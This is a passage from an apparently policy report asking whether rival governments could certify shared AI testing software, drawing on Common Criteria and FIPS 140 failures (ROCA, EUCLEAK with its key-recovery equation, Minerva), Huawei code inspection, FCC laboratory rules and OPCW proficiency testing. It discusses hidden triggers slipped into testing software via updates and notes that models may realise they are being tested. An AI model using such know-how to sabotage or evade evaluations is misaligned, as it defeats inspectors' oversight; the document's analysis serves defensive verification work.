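| China | State Cryptography Administration | National standard modelled on ISO/IEC 19790 | SM2, SM3, SM4 |
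| Russia | Federal Security Service (FSB) | The FSB's own requirements and classes | Kuznyechik, Streebog |

A Chinese module that encrypts only with SM4 could meet the same physical security requirements as an American one, yet have no approved cipher in the United States. China has published SM4, so NIST could easily run known-answer tests to check that the module implements it correctly, but NIST would also have to approve the cipher.

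The programmes may not use the same edition of ISO/IEC 19790. ISO published a new edition in February 2025 and withdrew the 2012 one, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC 19790:2025* (2025). FIPS 140-3 still uses the 2012 text.

None of these programmes appears to accept another's validations automatically, and cryptographic modules have no equivalent of the CCRA. Testing crosses borders more easily than validation does. ECSEC, a Japanese laboratory, offers testing for the US-Canadian programme (*CMVP Testing*), but NIST and the Cyber Centre still decide whether to validate the module. A Japanese company that wants validation in both markets therefore needs a decision from each programme.

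Products from rival countries can also enter the American queue. The November list includes modules from Alibaba Cloud and from Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker whose surveillance equipment US law bars federal agencies from buying. The CMVP can consider them because, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security points out, FIPS 140 has no requirements about a vendor's ownership, reputation or supply chain. A validation for Hikvision would mean that its module met the standard, but would not lift the ban on its cameras.

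Governments have some reason to keep their own lists of algorithms. After Dual_EC, delegates from several countries, including US allies, resisted two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, and in 2018 ISO declined to add them to its standard for lightweight ciphers. Russia's algorithms have raised similar doubts. The French cryptographer Léo Perrin showed in 2019 that a table used in Kuznyechik and Streebog has a strong mathematical structure that its designers had not disclosed. Nobody has turned that structure into a practical attack, but Perrin advised against using either algorithm until the designers explained it.

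Rival governments could copy this division for AI testing software by agreeing on how to examine a program while each approved its own task sets. Neither side would then have to rely on questions its rival had written. But the same model could pass one side's test and fail the other's, so the governments would still have to specify in their agreement which result counted.

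## What certified products have shown about the value of a certificate

Before copying any of these programmes, two rival governments would want to know how well certified products have held up when outsiders looked for flaws. In the largest study, *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic collected the records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates and wrote software to identify which of the products had known vulnerabilities.

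### Matching certificates to known vulnerabilities

The vulnerabilities came from a US government database, where analysts label each reported flaw with the products and versions it affects. Certificates have no such labels, so the software compared names. For a certified firewall with version number 5.1.2, it looked for an entry with the same vendor, a similar product name and a version number that also began with 5.1. An entry for version 5.1 counted, because a flaw in 5.1 probably affects 5.1.2 too.

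Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89 percent of them correct. They had set the software to avoid false matches even if it missed some true ones, and they did not measure how many it missed.

| What the software found | Number |
|---|---|
| Certificates examined (1,631 active, 3,725 archived) | 5,356 |
| Certificates linked to at least one product entry in the database | 684 |
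| Certificates with at least one known vulnerability | 362 |
| Vulnerabilities affecting those products | 3,114 |

The software found flaws in the products behind about 7 percent of all certificates, or 53 percent of those with a database entry. The lower figure is surely an underestimate, since the software could find nothing on a product without an entry. The higher one is probably an overestimate, because a product often gets an entry only when somebody reports a flaw in it.

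The study's best-known result is that 59 percent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date. That figure excludes smartcards, whose makers seldom report flaws to the database. The software found only two distinct flaws in smartcards, affecting 23 certificates.

The six-in-ten figure is a share of vulnerabilities, not products, and a few products may dominate it because a large operating system can have hundreds of known flaws. Outsiders have also had more years to find flaws in products with older certificates. But a certificate applies to a fixed version, so a flaw found later was normally there when the laboratory examined the product. Either the evaluators missed it or it was outside the agreed scope of the evaluation.

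The study cannot separate these explanations, because the software treated the whole product as certified. Janovsky and colleagues give the example of a network camera whose certification report includes the assumption that attackers cannot connect a malicious device to the camera's local network. The study would count any flaw exploitable from that network against the camera, even though the camera's evaluators had no reason to look for one.

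The other 41 percent of vulnerabilities were public before certification. Evaluators are supposed to search public sources, but they didn't necessarily miss these flaws, because a vendor may have fixed them in the version it submitted. Public documents often don't record which fixes a certified product includes, and the software matches version numbers loosely, so it would count a fixed flaw anyway.

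Janovsky and colleagues also asked whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or milder flaws. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The correlation between assurance level and the number of flaws was −0.02, effectively zero. The correlation with average severity was −0.28 for assurance level and −0.34 for the level of vulnerability analysis alone. They call these relationships strong, but they seem modest. Evaluators searching harder may explain them, and so may the fact that companies seek high levels mainly for simple products, which offer fewer ways to make a serious mistake.

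### ROCA, a shortcut in making keys

An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers. Anyone can see their product, but working back from the product to the primes should take impossibly long. Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so the German manufacturer Infineon used a shortcut in its cryptographic library. Every prime *p* that the library produced had the form

*p* = *kM* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

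where *M* is a fixed product of small primes that an attacker can work out. Only *k* and *a* were secret, which left far fewer possible primes than there should have been. For common key lengths, an attacker could try values derived from *a* and use a known mathematical method to recover the rest of the prime.

*ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key generated by a vulnerable device would cost at most $76 in rented computing time, and a 2,048-bit key about $40,000. The attacker needed only the public key. Vulnerable devices had held Common Criteria certificates at EAL 5 or above, and FIPS 140-2 validations, since at least 2012.

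Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* points out that BSI, the German certification body, had certified the function as part of the library, and that nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification. Infineon does not describe what the laboratory did with the primes. Ordinary functional tests would have shown nothing wrong, since every key worked and the random number generator was sound. The researchers found the pattern by statistically analysing a large number of keys from smartcards, without reading any code. Evaluators at EAL 5 do have the code, so they could have seen the formula, but they would have had to recognise that it was dangerous.

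The certificates were also little help in tracing which products were affected. In June 2017 an Austrian health provider sent EU governments a memo naming two affected products. Estonia's national identity cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty library, and the Estonian government learned of the problem only in September, shortly before an election with online voting.

### EUCLEAK, a leak in about 80 security evaluations

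Infineon's library had another serious flaw, this time in a signature method called ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number *k* and calculates

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

Here *d* is the long-term private key, and everything else except *k* is public. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can therefore rearrange the equation and obtain the key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *h*) mod *N*

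To find *k*⁻¹, the chip did a series of divisions whose timing depended on the numbers involved. Infineon disguised *k* by first multiplying it by a random number, but that number was short enough for an attacker to try every possibility. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, held an electromagnetic probe over the chip for a few minutes, read the timing from its signal, and computed the key in about a day. The attack worked on the YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group reproduced it.

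By Roche's count, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels, in which laboratories can read the source code. Two German certificates from 2012 cover chips with both this flaw and ROCA. Evaluators had strong reason to re-examine that library critically after 2017, but certification bodies kept issuing new certificates.

The eighty evaluations probably involved far fewer than eighty fresh examinations. Many covered new versions of the same chips, and according to Janovsky and colleagues, the laboratory that first examined a product usually re-examines it as well. The evaluators' failure to find the weakness is partly excusable, because Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the division method, and a 2020 research paper had described the method as safe. The laboratories apparently missed what the rest of their field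 had also missed, so adding another laboratory with the same training would not necessarily have helped.

### Minerva, a safe part in an unsafe product

The Athena IDProtect smartcard had a similar timing leak, called Minerva, with a different cause. Its developers built the card on a separately certified cryptographic toolbox from another company, Atmel. The toolbox offered both secure and fast functions, and its security target stated that the fast ones had no protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the card probably called the fast functions by mistake.

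Atmel's certificate was accurate, and a careful reader of its security target would have known which functions to avoid. The examination of the finished card should have caught the mistake, but evidently nobody checked which functions the card called. The parts of AI testing software often come from different authors too, so certifying the framework and the grader separately would leave the connection between them unexamined.

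### The terminal and the paperclip

A shop's card terminal has to protect customers' card details and PINs even from a dishonest shopkeeper. For *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) bought two models online for under $20 each. One, the Ingenico i3300, had a switch to detect opening and a mesh of fine wires to detect drilling, which protected the bank's cryptographic keys well. But the terminal sent the customer's PIN to the card unencrypted, along a line that ran through a tiny hole in the circuit board. A bent paperclip pushed through an opening in a compartment for extra cards reached the line and left no external mark.

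The terminal had passed Visa's security tests, which required that planting such a bug cost over $25,000, take more than ten hours or set off the terminal's defences. It had also passed a "Common Criteria" evaluation for APACS, the British banks' trade association. APACS would not name the laboratory or release its report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluators overlooked the hole or thought it too hard to exploit. Drimer and colleagues suspected that the requirement was impossible to meet, because a thin circuit slipped into the card slot would probably defeat any cheap terminal.

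Patel calls the device certified, and Visa had approved it, but it never had a Common Criteria certificate. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that then oversaw certification in the UK, told the researchers that the device had only been evaluated and that no certification body had reviewed the work. The case is therefore better evidence against trusting a laboratory alone than against certificates. It also shows how easily a seller can use the Common Criteria name without a certificate.

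### How flaws get through a security evaluation

Patel sorts the failures that evaluators meet into nine classes, by the stage at which they surface. One class is a boundary in the wrong place, which may happen because marketing staff push to certify as much as possible or because a consultant looks for the smallest claim that will earn a certificate. Certifiers sometimes object. The revision history of one published security target records that the boundary was expanded in response to a certifier's reports.

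Another class covers products that do not behave as their security targets claim. Patel thinks this is rarely deliberate. Companies copy claims from an earlier product, or write them from a specification sheet instead of the product version sent to the laboratory. Prescribed tests work best for this class because evaluators can compare each claim with what the device does.

Vulnerability analysis is much less reliable. In the American style of evaluation, evaluators search public sources for known flaws and then try attacks based on them, assuming an attacker with basic skills. If nobody tells them that the product contains an old software library, they can't look up that library's flaws. Finding an unknown flaw still depends on the evaluators' judgement and how much time they have left.

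The last class is drift after certification. An administrator enables an outdated encryption method so that one old computer can connect, or forgets to switch off a troubleshooting feature, and the product leaves its certified configuration unnoticed. Patel suggests giving every device a command that reports whether it is still in that configuration. This would help an honest operator, but inspectors could not rely on the report if the host controlled the machine.

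According to Patel, vendors could prevent seven of the nine classes of failure by preparing better. The other two, limited vulnerability analysis and drift, come from the way certification itself works. Patel bases the taxonomy on public documents and on experience at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and does not estimate how common each failure is.

### The fix or the certificate

Suppose a company has version 5.1 of its firewall certified in March, and in June somebody publishes a way to break into it. The company releases a fix, version 5.1.1, within days, but the certificate covers only version 5.1. A ministry that uses the firewall must then either install the uncertified update or keep running a certified version with a publicly known vulnerability.

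Most security staff would rightly install the update, but doing so would break a purchasing rule that requires the certified version. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) warns that vendors may also hesitate to improve a certified product because changes break the certification, which can leave vulnerabilities in place for longer than necessary.

By July 2024, Infineon had a working fix for the flaw described in EUCLEAK, but when Roche published the attack that September, the repaired library had apparently not yet passed a Common Criteria certification. For a time, a customer who wanted a certified Infineon library could get only the flawed one. Most chips already in use could not take the update.

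The CCRA has a procedure for smaller changes, called assurance continuity. The developer writes a confidential impact analysis report explaining what it has changed. If the certification body agrees that the change is minor, it publishes a maintenance report, and the laboratory doesn't have to repeat its work.

Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products in which a vulnerability had been found since certification. One update left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual to keep it switched off. Another fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public before the certificate was issued. Several dismissed a flaw as outside the target of evaluation and gave their reasons only in the secret report. Some of those reasons may have been good, but a foreign government could not check them.

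Certificates on the common list have a five-year limit, but that is a long time in software. In 40 percent of cases in the Masaryk study, the vulnerability became public while the certificate was still valid. Certification bodies do not seem to respond by ending certificates early. The researchers found 43 certificates that had lasted less than a year, and only two of those were for products with a known vulnerability. Mariia Bakhtina, a member of the Masaryk group, told Zorz that a buyer also cannot tell from the certification document alone whether the certificate is still active.

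Inspectors of AI models would see the dilemma differently from a ministry with a firewall, because an update is an obvious way to slip a hidden trigger into AI testing software after the laboratory has finished evaluating it. A rule that any change ends the certificate is a nuisance for buyers, but it would protect inspectors, who could refuse the new version until their own experts had read every changed line.

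### In defence of certificates

A certificate does not guarantee that a product has no flaws, so it can be accurate even if someone later breaks the product. This is a better defense of the network camera's certificate than of the Infineon chips' certificates, because the chips' main purpose was to protect secret keys and their evaluations were meant to cover skilled attackers.

Counts of public failures also leave out the flaws that laboratories caught. For instance, a vulnerability database would not include the many flaws that companies corrected during FIPS 140 testing. Companies may also write more careful code because they know an evaluator will read it, but nobody has measured this effect.

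Comparing certified products with uncertified ones is a poor test of a certificate's value, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. Certified products tend to come from companies that sell to governments and can afford a security evaluation, and such companies may have better engineers. Their products also attract more attackers and researchers, so more of their flaws become public. Janovsky and colleagues found that the most common types of flaw in certified products, led by buffer overflows, resemble those in open-source software. This suggests that certification doesn't eliminate any familiar kind of mistake, but it doesn't show whether certified products have fewer of them.

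Using a product with a known flaw can still be much safer than going without it. EUCLEAK requires an attacker to obtain the device, open it and use specialist equipment, and Roche advises people to keep using their YubiKeys because logging in without one is riskier.

### Accidents and sabotage

All four of these flaws look like accidents. A government that relies on a certificate should therefore expect some serious accidental flaws to remain, even at high assurance levels.

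Outsiders were able to find all four because the products were on open sale. AI testing software with secret questions would get much less outside scrutiny. Drimer and colleagues thought "a hostile laboratory" might be the next best option where the people relying on a product could not evaluate it themselves. They also proposed paying outsiders $10,000 for each vulnerability found in a product certified at EAL 3, and $100,000 at EAL 4. A rival government's experts would be about as hostile as evaluators can be and would need no reward, but they might keep quiet about a flaw they could use themselves.

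There is very little evidence about deliberate flaws. The database behind the Masaryk study classifies vulnerabilities by the type of mistake, not by intent, and a competent saboteur would make a planted flaw look like a mistake. A few of the 3,114 could therefore be deliberate. The evidence against Dual_EC, the best-documented suspected case, came from outside cryptographers and leaked memos rather than laboratory tests. The common list shows only products that passed, so the public would probably never hear about a planted trigger that an evaluator caught. A direct test would be to hide triggers in sample products, send them to several laboratories and count how many triggers they found. None of these studies tried that, so the share of deliberate flaws that a security evaluation catches is unknown.

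## How rival states have treated each other's certificates and laboratories

Nobody knows how many planted flaws a laboratory would catch, so a government that relies on one also has to consider who controls it. Rival governments have faced this problem for years with network equipment. They have accepted criteria for judging products far more readily than they have accepted a rival's products, laboratories or certificates.

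### The same criteria in China and Russia

China has published the Common Criteria as a national standard, GB/T 18336, since 2001. The current version, *Cybersecurity technology—Evaluation criteria for IT security* (2024), from China's market regulator, SAMR, took effect in November 2024. The parts that list the security requirements are identical to the 2022 international edition, and so is China's version of the methodology, so evaluators in China and Germany work from much the same text.

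China is outside the CCRA, and no CCRA member has promised to recognise its certificates. Western researchers have linked its best-known certification body, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. That link alone need not bar China from membership, since Spain's certification body is also part of an intelligence service. But China would need the consent of all 36 members to join, and to issue recognised certificates it would have to let foreign certifiers read its files.

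Russia adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard in 2002, but its regulator, FSTEC, now grades products on its own scale. Russian certification has also long included a check for "undeclared capabilities", functions that the product's documents don't mention. This check requires the source code and is closer to a search for hidden triggers than most Common Criteria work is.

Newer international schemes have the same gap. The European Commission joined a forum on security labels for connected devices in November 2026, and its *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative (GCLI)* (2026) listed eleven countries alongside the Commission, but not China or Russia.

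### Huawei's Spanish certificates

A Chinese company can get a recognised certificate by applying abroad. In July 2023 Spain's certification body, CCN, certified a software library that Huawei uses in many of its products. According to CCN's *Certification Report* (2023), Huawei had applied four years earlier, and a commercial laboratory, DEKRA, examined the library at EAL 4, the lowest level at which evaluators see source code. The library met every requirement.

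A government worried about Chinese interference would learn very little from this certificate. The security target lists no threats. It assumes that the applications sending data to the library are not malicious, and that the people who install and use it are trustworthy. CCN acknowledges that the library has publicly known potential vulnerabilities, and explains that these assumptions remove the ways to exploit them. The library also checks messages with a simple checksum, which catches accidental errors, but anyone who altered a message on purpose could recalculate the checksum to match.

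Other Huawei certificates rest on more demanding claims, but they don't seem to have affected the restrictions on the company. US law has barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment since 2018. Sweden, which issues certificates under the CCRA, excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in 2020. Even Spain cancelled a contract of about €10 million for Huawei equipment in its research network in August 2025. No government is known to have lifted a restriction because of a certificate, though certificates may have helped Huawei in ordinary tenders that ask for one.

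A government can believe everything in the Spanish report and still exclude Huawei. A certificate covers one fixed version of a product, whereas the governments that exclude Huawei worry mainly about what Beijing might order the company to do later, perhaps through an update. The same reasoning would apply to AI testing software from a rival state, unless the inspectors could freeze the version they use.

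### Hostile members of the CCRA

Several pairs of CCRA members have hostile relations, or none. India, Pakistan, Israel and Malaysia had all signed the new text by September 2014. The current list of members from Common Criteria gives these roles:

| Pair | Issues certificates | Only recognises them |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | India | Pakistan |
| Malaysia and Israel | Malaysia | Israel |
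| Pakistan and Israel | Neither | Both |
| Türkiye and Greece | Türkiye | Greece |
| Türkiye and Cyprus | Türkiye | Cyprus |

On paper, Pakistan's defence ministry plans to recognise certificates from an Indian government body, and Greece's representative, its National Intelligence Service, plans to recognise certificates from Türkiye. Because a new participant needs the consent of every existing one, Türkiye must have agreed to Cyprus's entry in 2025, although it does not recognise the Cypriot government.

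In each of these pairs, at most one side issues certificates. Pakistan and Israel don't issue any, so India and Malaysia never have to decide whether to trust them. The CCRA therefore provides no example of the case that matters most here, in which two rivals each depend on the other's experts.

There is also no public evidence that any of these states has relied on its adversary's certificates. This is only weak evidence that they have refused to, because governments rarely explain why they chose a particular firewall. They may never have needed to decide, since they can buy products certified by the United States, Germany or Japan. Membership has almost no downside for them, and the exception for classified information covers the purchases they would worry about most.

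### Britain's inspection of Huawei's code

A government that doubts a foreign certificate can examine the product itself, as Britain did with Huawei's products for a decade. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. It belongs to Huawei's British subsidiary, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* reports that Huawei paid for the centre, but that its staff were independent of the company and the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired its oversight board.

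The staff could read Huawei's source code, but the equipment in a telephone exchange runs a binary, the program that a compiler produces from that code. An inspector can learn about the exchange from the source only if someone can show that the binary came from it. The obvious method is to compile the source again and compare the new binary with the installed one, for instance by their hashes.

Compiling the same source twice often gives two slightly different files, because the tools may record the date, folder names or the order in which they processed the files in the output. Any of these differences changes the hash, so a mismatch could come from a different clock or from a hidden function. To rule out the harmless causes, the developer has to fix the compiler version, settings, libraries and recorded time so that anyone can repeat the build exactly.

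Capacity Media reports that the centre could not reproduce the builds of the four Huawei products it studied in depth. The NCSC wanted the centre to be able to match installed binaries to source code routinely, but Huawei had not made the necessary changes part of its normal development process. ITPro's *UK gov* reports that the oversight board could therefore offer only "limited assurance".

The centre did learn a lot about the quality of the code. In March 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, as quoted in Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). One product for mobile networks contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, in four different versions, so fixing one copy could leave the others vulnerable. The board did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects. HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) recorded considerable progress on matching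 source code to binaries but no overall improvement in engineering during 2020.

Some of this criticism could apply to other companies. A 2020 message to a cryptography mailing list, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, argued that hardly anyone achieves repeatable builds for operating systems or device software, and that it was unfair to demand them only of Huawei. The complaint is reasonable, but without repeatable builds the inspector still can't tell which program is running.

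In July 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. New American export controls had cut the company off from many of its chip suppliers, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it could no longer oversee products built with unfamiliar replacement chips. Britain had not announced the discovery of a back door. Inspectors had had access to Huawei's source code for ten years, but their work still depended on a supply chain that another government could disrupt.

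Matching software to its source code should be easier for AI testing software, which is much smaller than mobile network software. Many testing frameworks are written in Python, and Python programs are normally distributed as readable source. But the libraries they rely on are often compiled, so the two governments would have to require repeatable builds from the start.

### Russia's reviews of Western code

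Russia has made source code inspection a condition for selling some products there. Reuters reported in June 2017 that, according to the records of the Russian regulator FSTEC, the agency had reviewed the code of 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013 and carried out 28 reviews in the following three years. Cisco, IBM and SAP had allowed reviews. The reviewers usually worked in a secure "clean room" where they could read the code but not copy it.

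Symantec, an American security company, stopped co-operating because it thought one of the Russian laboratories was too close to the government, not because it doubted the laboratory's competence.

That October, Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a Russian company review ArcSight, a program the Pentagon used to detect attacks on its networks. Hewlett Packard Enterprise said the review took place at its own premises outside Russia and no code left the building. No attack is publicly known to have resulted from such a review, but a reviewer can remember a weakness without copying any code. In 2018 Congress required suppliers to tell the Pentagon when they had let certain foreign governments see their code.

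Britain's centre and Russia's clean rooms used broadly the same method, and in both cases the government whose experts did the reviewing regarded it as protection. American officials saw the Russian reviews as a search for flaws to exploit. Both views can be right, because a weakness has to be found before anyone can fix it or exploit it. An agreement on AI testing software would have the same problem if one side's agencies also used that software at home.

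Offering source code for inspection hasn't persuaded the rival government. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened several centres where outsiders could read its source code. The United States still banned sales of Kaspersky's software in June 2024, citing Russia's jurisdiction over the company.

### Chinese laboratories and the American market

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) provides the clearest case of a state rejecting a rival's laboratories. It requires many electronic devices to be tested before they go on sale. The tests check matters such as radio interference, not security, and much of the testing takes place in China. In 2024, American laboratories tested only 3.6 percent of the devices that received an FCC identification number.

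The FCC changed its rules in May 2025 so that it no longer recognises a laboratory if a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China, owns at least 10 percent of it or has the power to direct it. By 30 April 2026, 23 laboratories had lost recognition or failed to get or renew it, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026). Several were joint ventures with well-known Western testing companies, such as UL of the United States and TÜV Rheinland of Germany.

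One of the 23 was Telecommunication Technology Labs (CTTL) in Beijing, which had contributed to thousands of approvals since 2007. According to the FCC's *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), CTTL belongs to a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and it readily confirmed that it was wholly state-owned. The laboratory argued that it followed ISO/IEC 17025 strictly and that the FCC's action was "unsupported by any evidence relating to quality or technical competence".

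The laboratory lost its FCC recognition on 12 February 2026 because the Chinese state could direct it. Under the rules, that was enough "whether or not" the state had ever done so. The FCC did not dispute the laboratory's competence or accuse it of falsifying a result, and it still accepts tests the laboratory carried out before losing recognition.

American accreditors had judged the Chinese laboratories competent. The United States has no recognition agreement with China that covers these laboratories, so an FCC-approved accreditor had to assess them, and the only accreditors approved for China were American. The FCC points out that accreditors do not consider national security, so their findings of competence did not protect the laboratories once the issue became who controlled them.

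The ownership rule would be hard to defend if false results were the only danger. Anyone can buy a phone and measure its radio emissions again, so a laboratory that falsified results would risk exposure. The FCC also has other ways to deal with dishonesty. In June 2026 it began proceedings against a laboratory that had apparently provided false results repeatedly (FCC 2026).

But the FCC was also worried about theft. Laboratories handle unreleased devices and confidential documents about them, and repeating a test does not reveal whether someone leaked those secrets. The risk of theft is a stronger argument for the rule, and it would apply even more to a laboratory that held the secret questions for testing AI models.

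The dispute is also about trade. On 30 April the FCC proposed to stop recognising all laboratories in countries that have no agreement to treat American ones equally. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said more than 75 percent of testing took place in countries that had refused such a commitment. Under the proposal, a laboratory could lose recognition because of its location, even if a private Western company owned it.

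Common Criteria evaluators have also kept their official work out of China, although they do some preparation there. Applus+ Laboratories, a Spanish testing company, obtained American accreditation for its Shanghai laboratory to evaluate IT products under the Common Criteria. The Shanghai staff carry out pre-evaluations, and the official evaluation then takes place in Spain. Only the company's Spanish laboratories have the Spanish certification body's approval.

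### European proposals on high-risk suppliers

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law to bar high-risk suppliers from obtaining European cybersecurity certificates or examining other companies' products. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Cybersecurity Act 2* explains that the Commission could designate a country as a serious risk to the supply chain and treat the companies that country controls as high-risk suppliers. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' equipment from critical parts of their networks.

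One sign of a risky country would be a law that makes companies report newly found vulnerabilities to the authorities early. China has had such a rule since 2021, and the reports go to the same ministry that controls the Beijing laboratory.

The European Commission's *Cybersecurity package questions answers* argues that supply chain security now depends not only on a product's technical security but also on risks such as foreign interference. On that reasoning, the original plan could have denied a certificate to a Chinese product with no technical flaws. Today a Chinese company can hire a European laboratory, as ZTE did for its optical network equipment.

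China objected to the EU's proposed rules at the World Trade Organization in June. It called the criteria arbitrary and asked the EU to delete or substantially amend the rules, according to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) reports that several EU governments also had doubts. They questioned whether the EU had the power to make such decisions, since national security is a matter for each member state.

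By the end of November, EU governments had reportedly dropped the plan to designate countries. Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico, attributes the decision to fear of economic retaliation from Beijing. The EU would assess companies individually and could still ban their equipment. Huawei is likely to remain exposed to restrictions, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The proposal is not yet law, and it is unclear whether a high-risk company would still lose access to certificates.

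### Laboratories that test for chemical weapons

Rival states share laboratories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, sends samples to "designated" laboratories in member states. The list changes from year to year, but the United States, Russia and China have all had laboratories on it, as have India and Pakistan. Many of these laboratories belong to a defence ministry or an army, and would fail the FCC's ownership rule if these states applied it to each other.

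To qualify, a laboratory needs ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation and must do well in the OPCW's proficiency tests. For the tests of environmental samples, these work as follows:

1. The organisers, who include volunteer laboratories, add small amounts of relevant chemicals to samples such as soil or water. These may be warfare agents, or substances left behind when an agent is made or breaks down.
2. Each participating laboratory receives the samples without knowing what is in them, and has 15 days to identify the chemicals and submit its evidence. It must normally confirm each one by two different techniques.
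3. The evaluators compare the report with what the organisers put in. A laboratory that finds everything and documents it properly gets an A. Missing a chemical lowers the grade, and reporting one that isn't there means failing the test.
4. A laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, in three successive tests. It has to take part at least once a year to stay on the list, and a poor result can lead to suspension.

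Accreditation alone is not enough. A laboratory that gets worse should be found out within a year or so, but periodic assessments under the CCRA can be five years apart, and they don't test whether a laboratory can find a planted flaw.

The OPCW has further safeguards for real samples. The inspected state may keep a portion of each sample, so it can run its own analysis if it disputes the result. When samples leave the site, at least two designated laboratories must analyse them. The OPCW's laboratory divides the material and adds control samples, some clean and some containing a known chemical. A laboratory could hide a nerve agent only if it guessed which samples were real and the other laboratory also missed or concealed the agent.

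The controls caused a public argument in 2018, after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said that a Swiss laboratory had found a different substance, BZ, in the samples. The OPCW replied that its own laboratory had put a chemical related to BZ in a control sample to check the quality of the work. Russia continued to reject Britain's account of who was responsible, which the laboratory analysis could not settle.

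### Why this works for chemicals

The organisers of a proficiency test know what the sample contains because they made it. They can judge Russian and American chemists against the same known answer, so neither government has to trust the other's accreditor. The correct answer for a given sample is also the same in every laboratory, so two laboratories that disagree can look for the mistake in their data.

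Secrecy is also easier to manage with chemical samples. A sample from a chemical plant could reveal a commercial process, but inspectors who analyse it on site can set their equipment to show only chemicals relevant to the treaty. The samples also pass through an international organisation backed by a binding treaty, whereas the CCRA is non-binding and has no inspectors of its own.

Rivals with laboratories on the list have agreed on what makes a laboratory good enough, which is more than they have managed for security evaluations, but they may not have agreed to depend on one another. The OPCW does not normally announce which laboratories analysed a particular sample, and it can choose ones from states with no stake in the dispute. The United States may therefore never have had to rely on a Russian laboratory's result in a case that mattered to it.

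Security laboratories could copy part of the method by examining programs in which an organiser had planted triggers. They would have a harder job than the chemists, who can compare an unknown substance with a large database of known ones. No such database exists for hidden triggers, and a laboratory that found every trigger in the practice programs might still miss a kind the organiser had not thought of.

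## What a certificate for AI testing software would have to cover

A laboratory can recognise a planted trigger only if it has a written description of how the software should behave without one. Under the Common Criteria, two governments would put this description in a protection profile. Nobody appears to have written such a profile for AI testing software. A certificate based on one would cover less than an inspector might assume.

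### Secure, correct and valid

Suppose certified software reports that a rival's model solved 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks. An inspector who relies on that figure needs the software to be secure, so that nobody can alter the result or use the software to steal secrets. The software must also be correct, meaning that applying its published rules to the model's answers gives 30 percent. Finally, the score must be valid, meaning that it reflects how well the model could attack real systems.

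Software can have any of these properties without the others. A well-protected program can calculate scores incorrectly, and a program that calculates them correctly may be counting solutions to puzzles that have little to do with real attacks.

The Common Criteria were written for security and suit it best, but they can also cover, to a limited extent, whether testing software gives correct results. If a protection profile lists correct results as something to protect, the grader becomes a security function, and evaluators must test whether it behaves as described. This works when the grader follows a fixed rule. When the grader is a language model, evaluators can only compare its marks with those of careful human markers, who sometimes disagree with each other.

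Validity would be almost impossible to certify. If a security target requires the software to run forty tasks and count the solutions, evaluators can check that it does. But whether those tasks measure hacking ability is a question about AI and hacking, which evaluators of IT products have no method for answering. AI researchers don't have a reliable method either. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current tests often fail to predict real-world performance.

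A score can mislead even when the grading is faultless. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), several national AI institutes tested two open models on Intercode, a set of 79 hacking tasks. A language model then scanned the records for problems the tested models had not caused. In about half the runs, the model tried to open a file that was missing, corrupted or in the wrong format. Failures to reach the internet occurred in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks and in very few of the easy ones, so some tasks may have been hard mainly because the model couldn't go online. Software that recorded all this accurately would have been secure and correct, but its score could still have understated what the models could do. Models may also realise they are in a simulation, which Seah and colleagues give as one reason to make test tools realistic.

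### A protection profile, as an illustration

This profile is only an illustration, and no government or standards body has proposed it. It assumes that inspectors bring the software to a data centre in the inspected country and run it there on a sealed machine.

The assets to protect are the correct results, the secret test tasks and the model's weights. The model's answers may need protection too, since they could reveal something about how the developer trained it.

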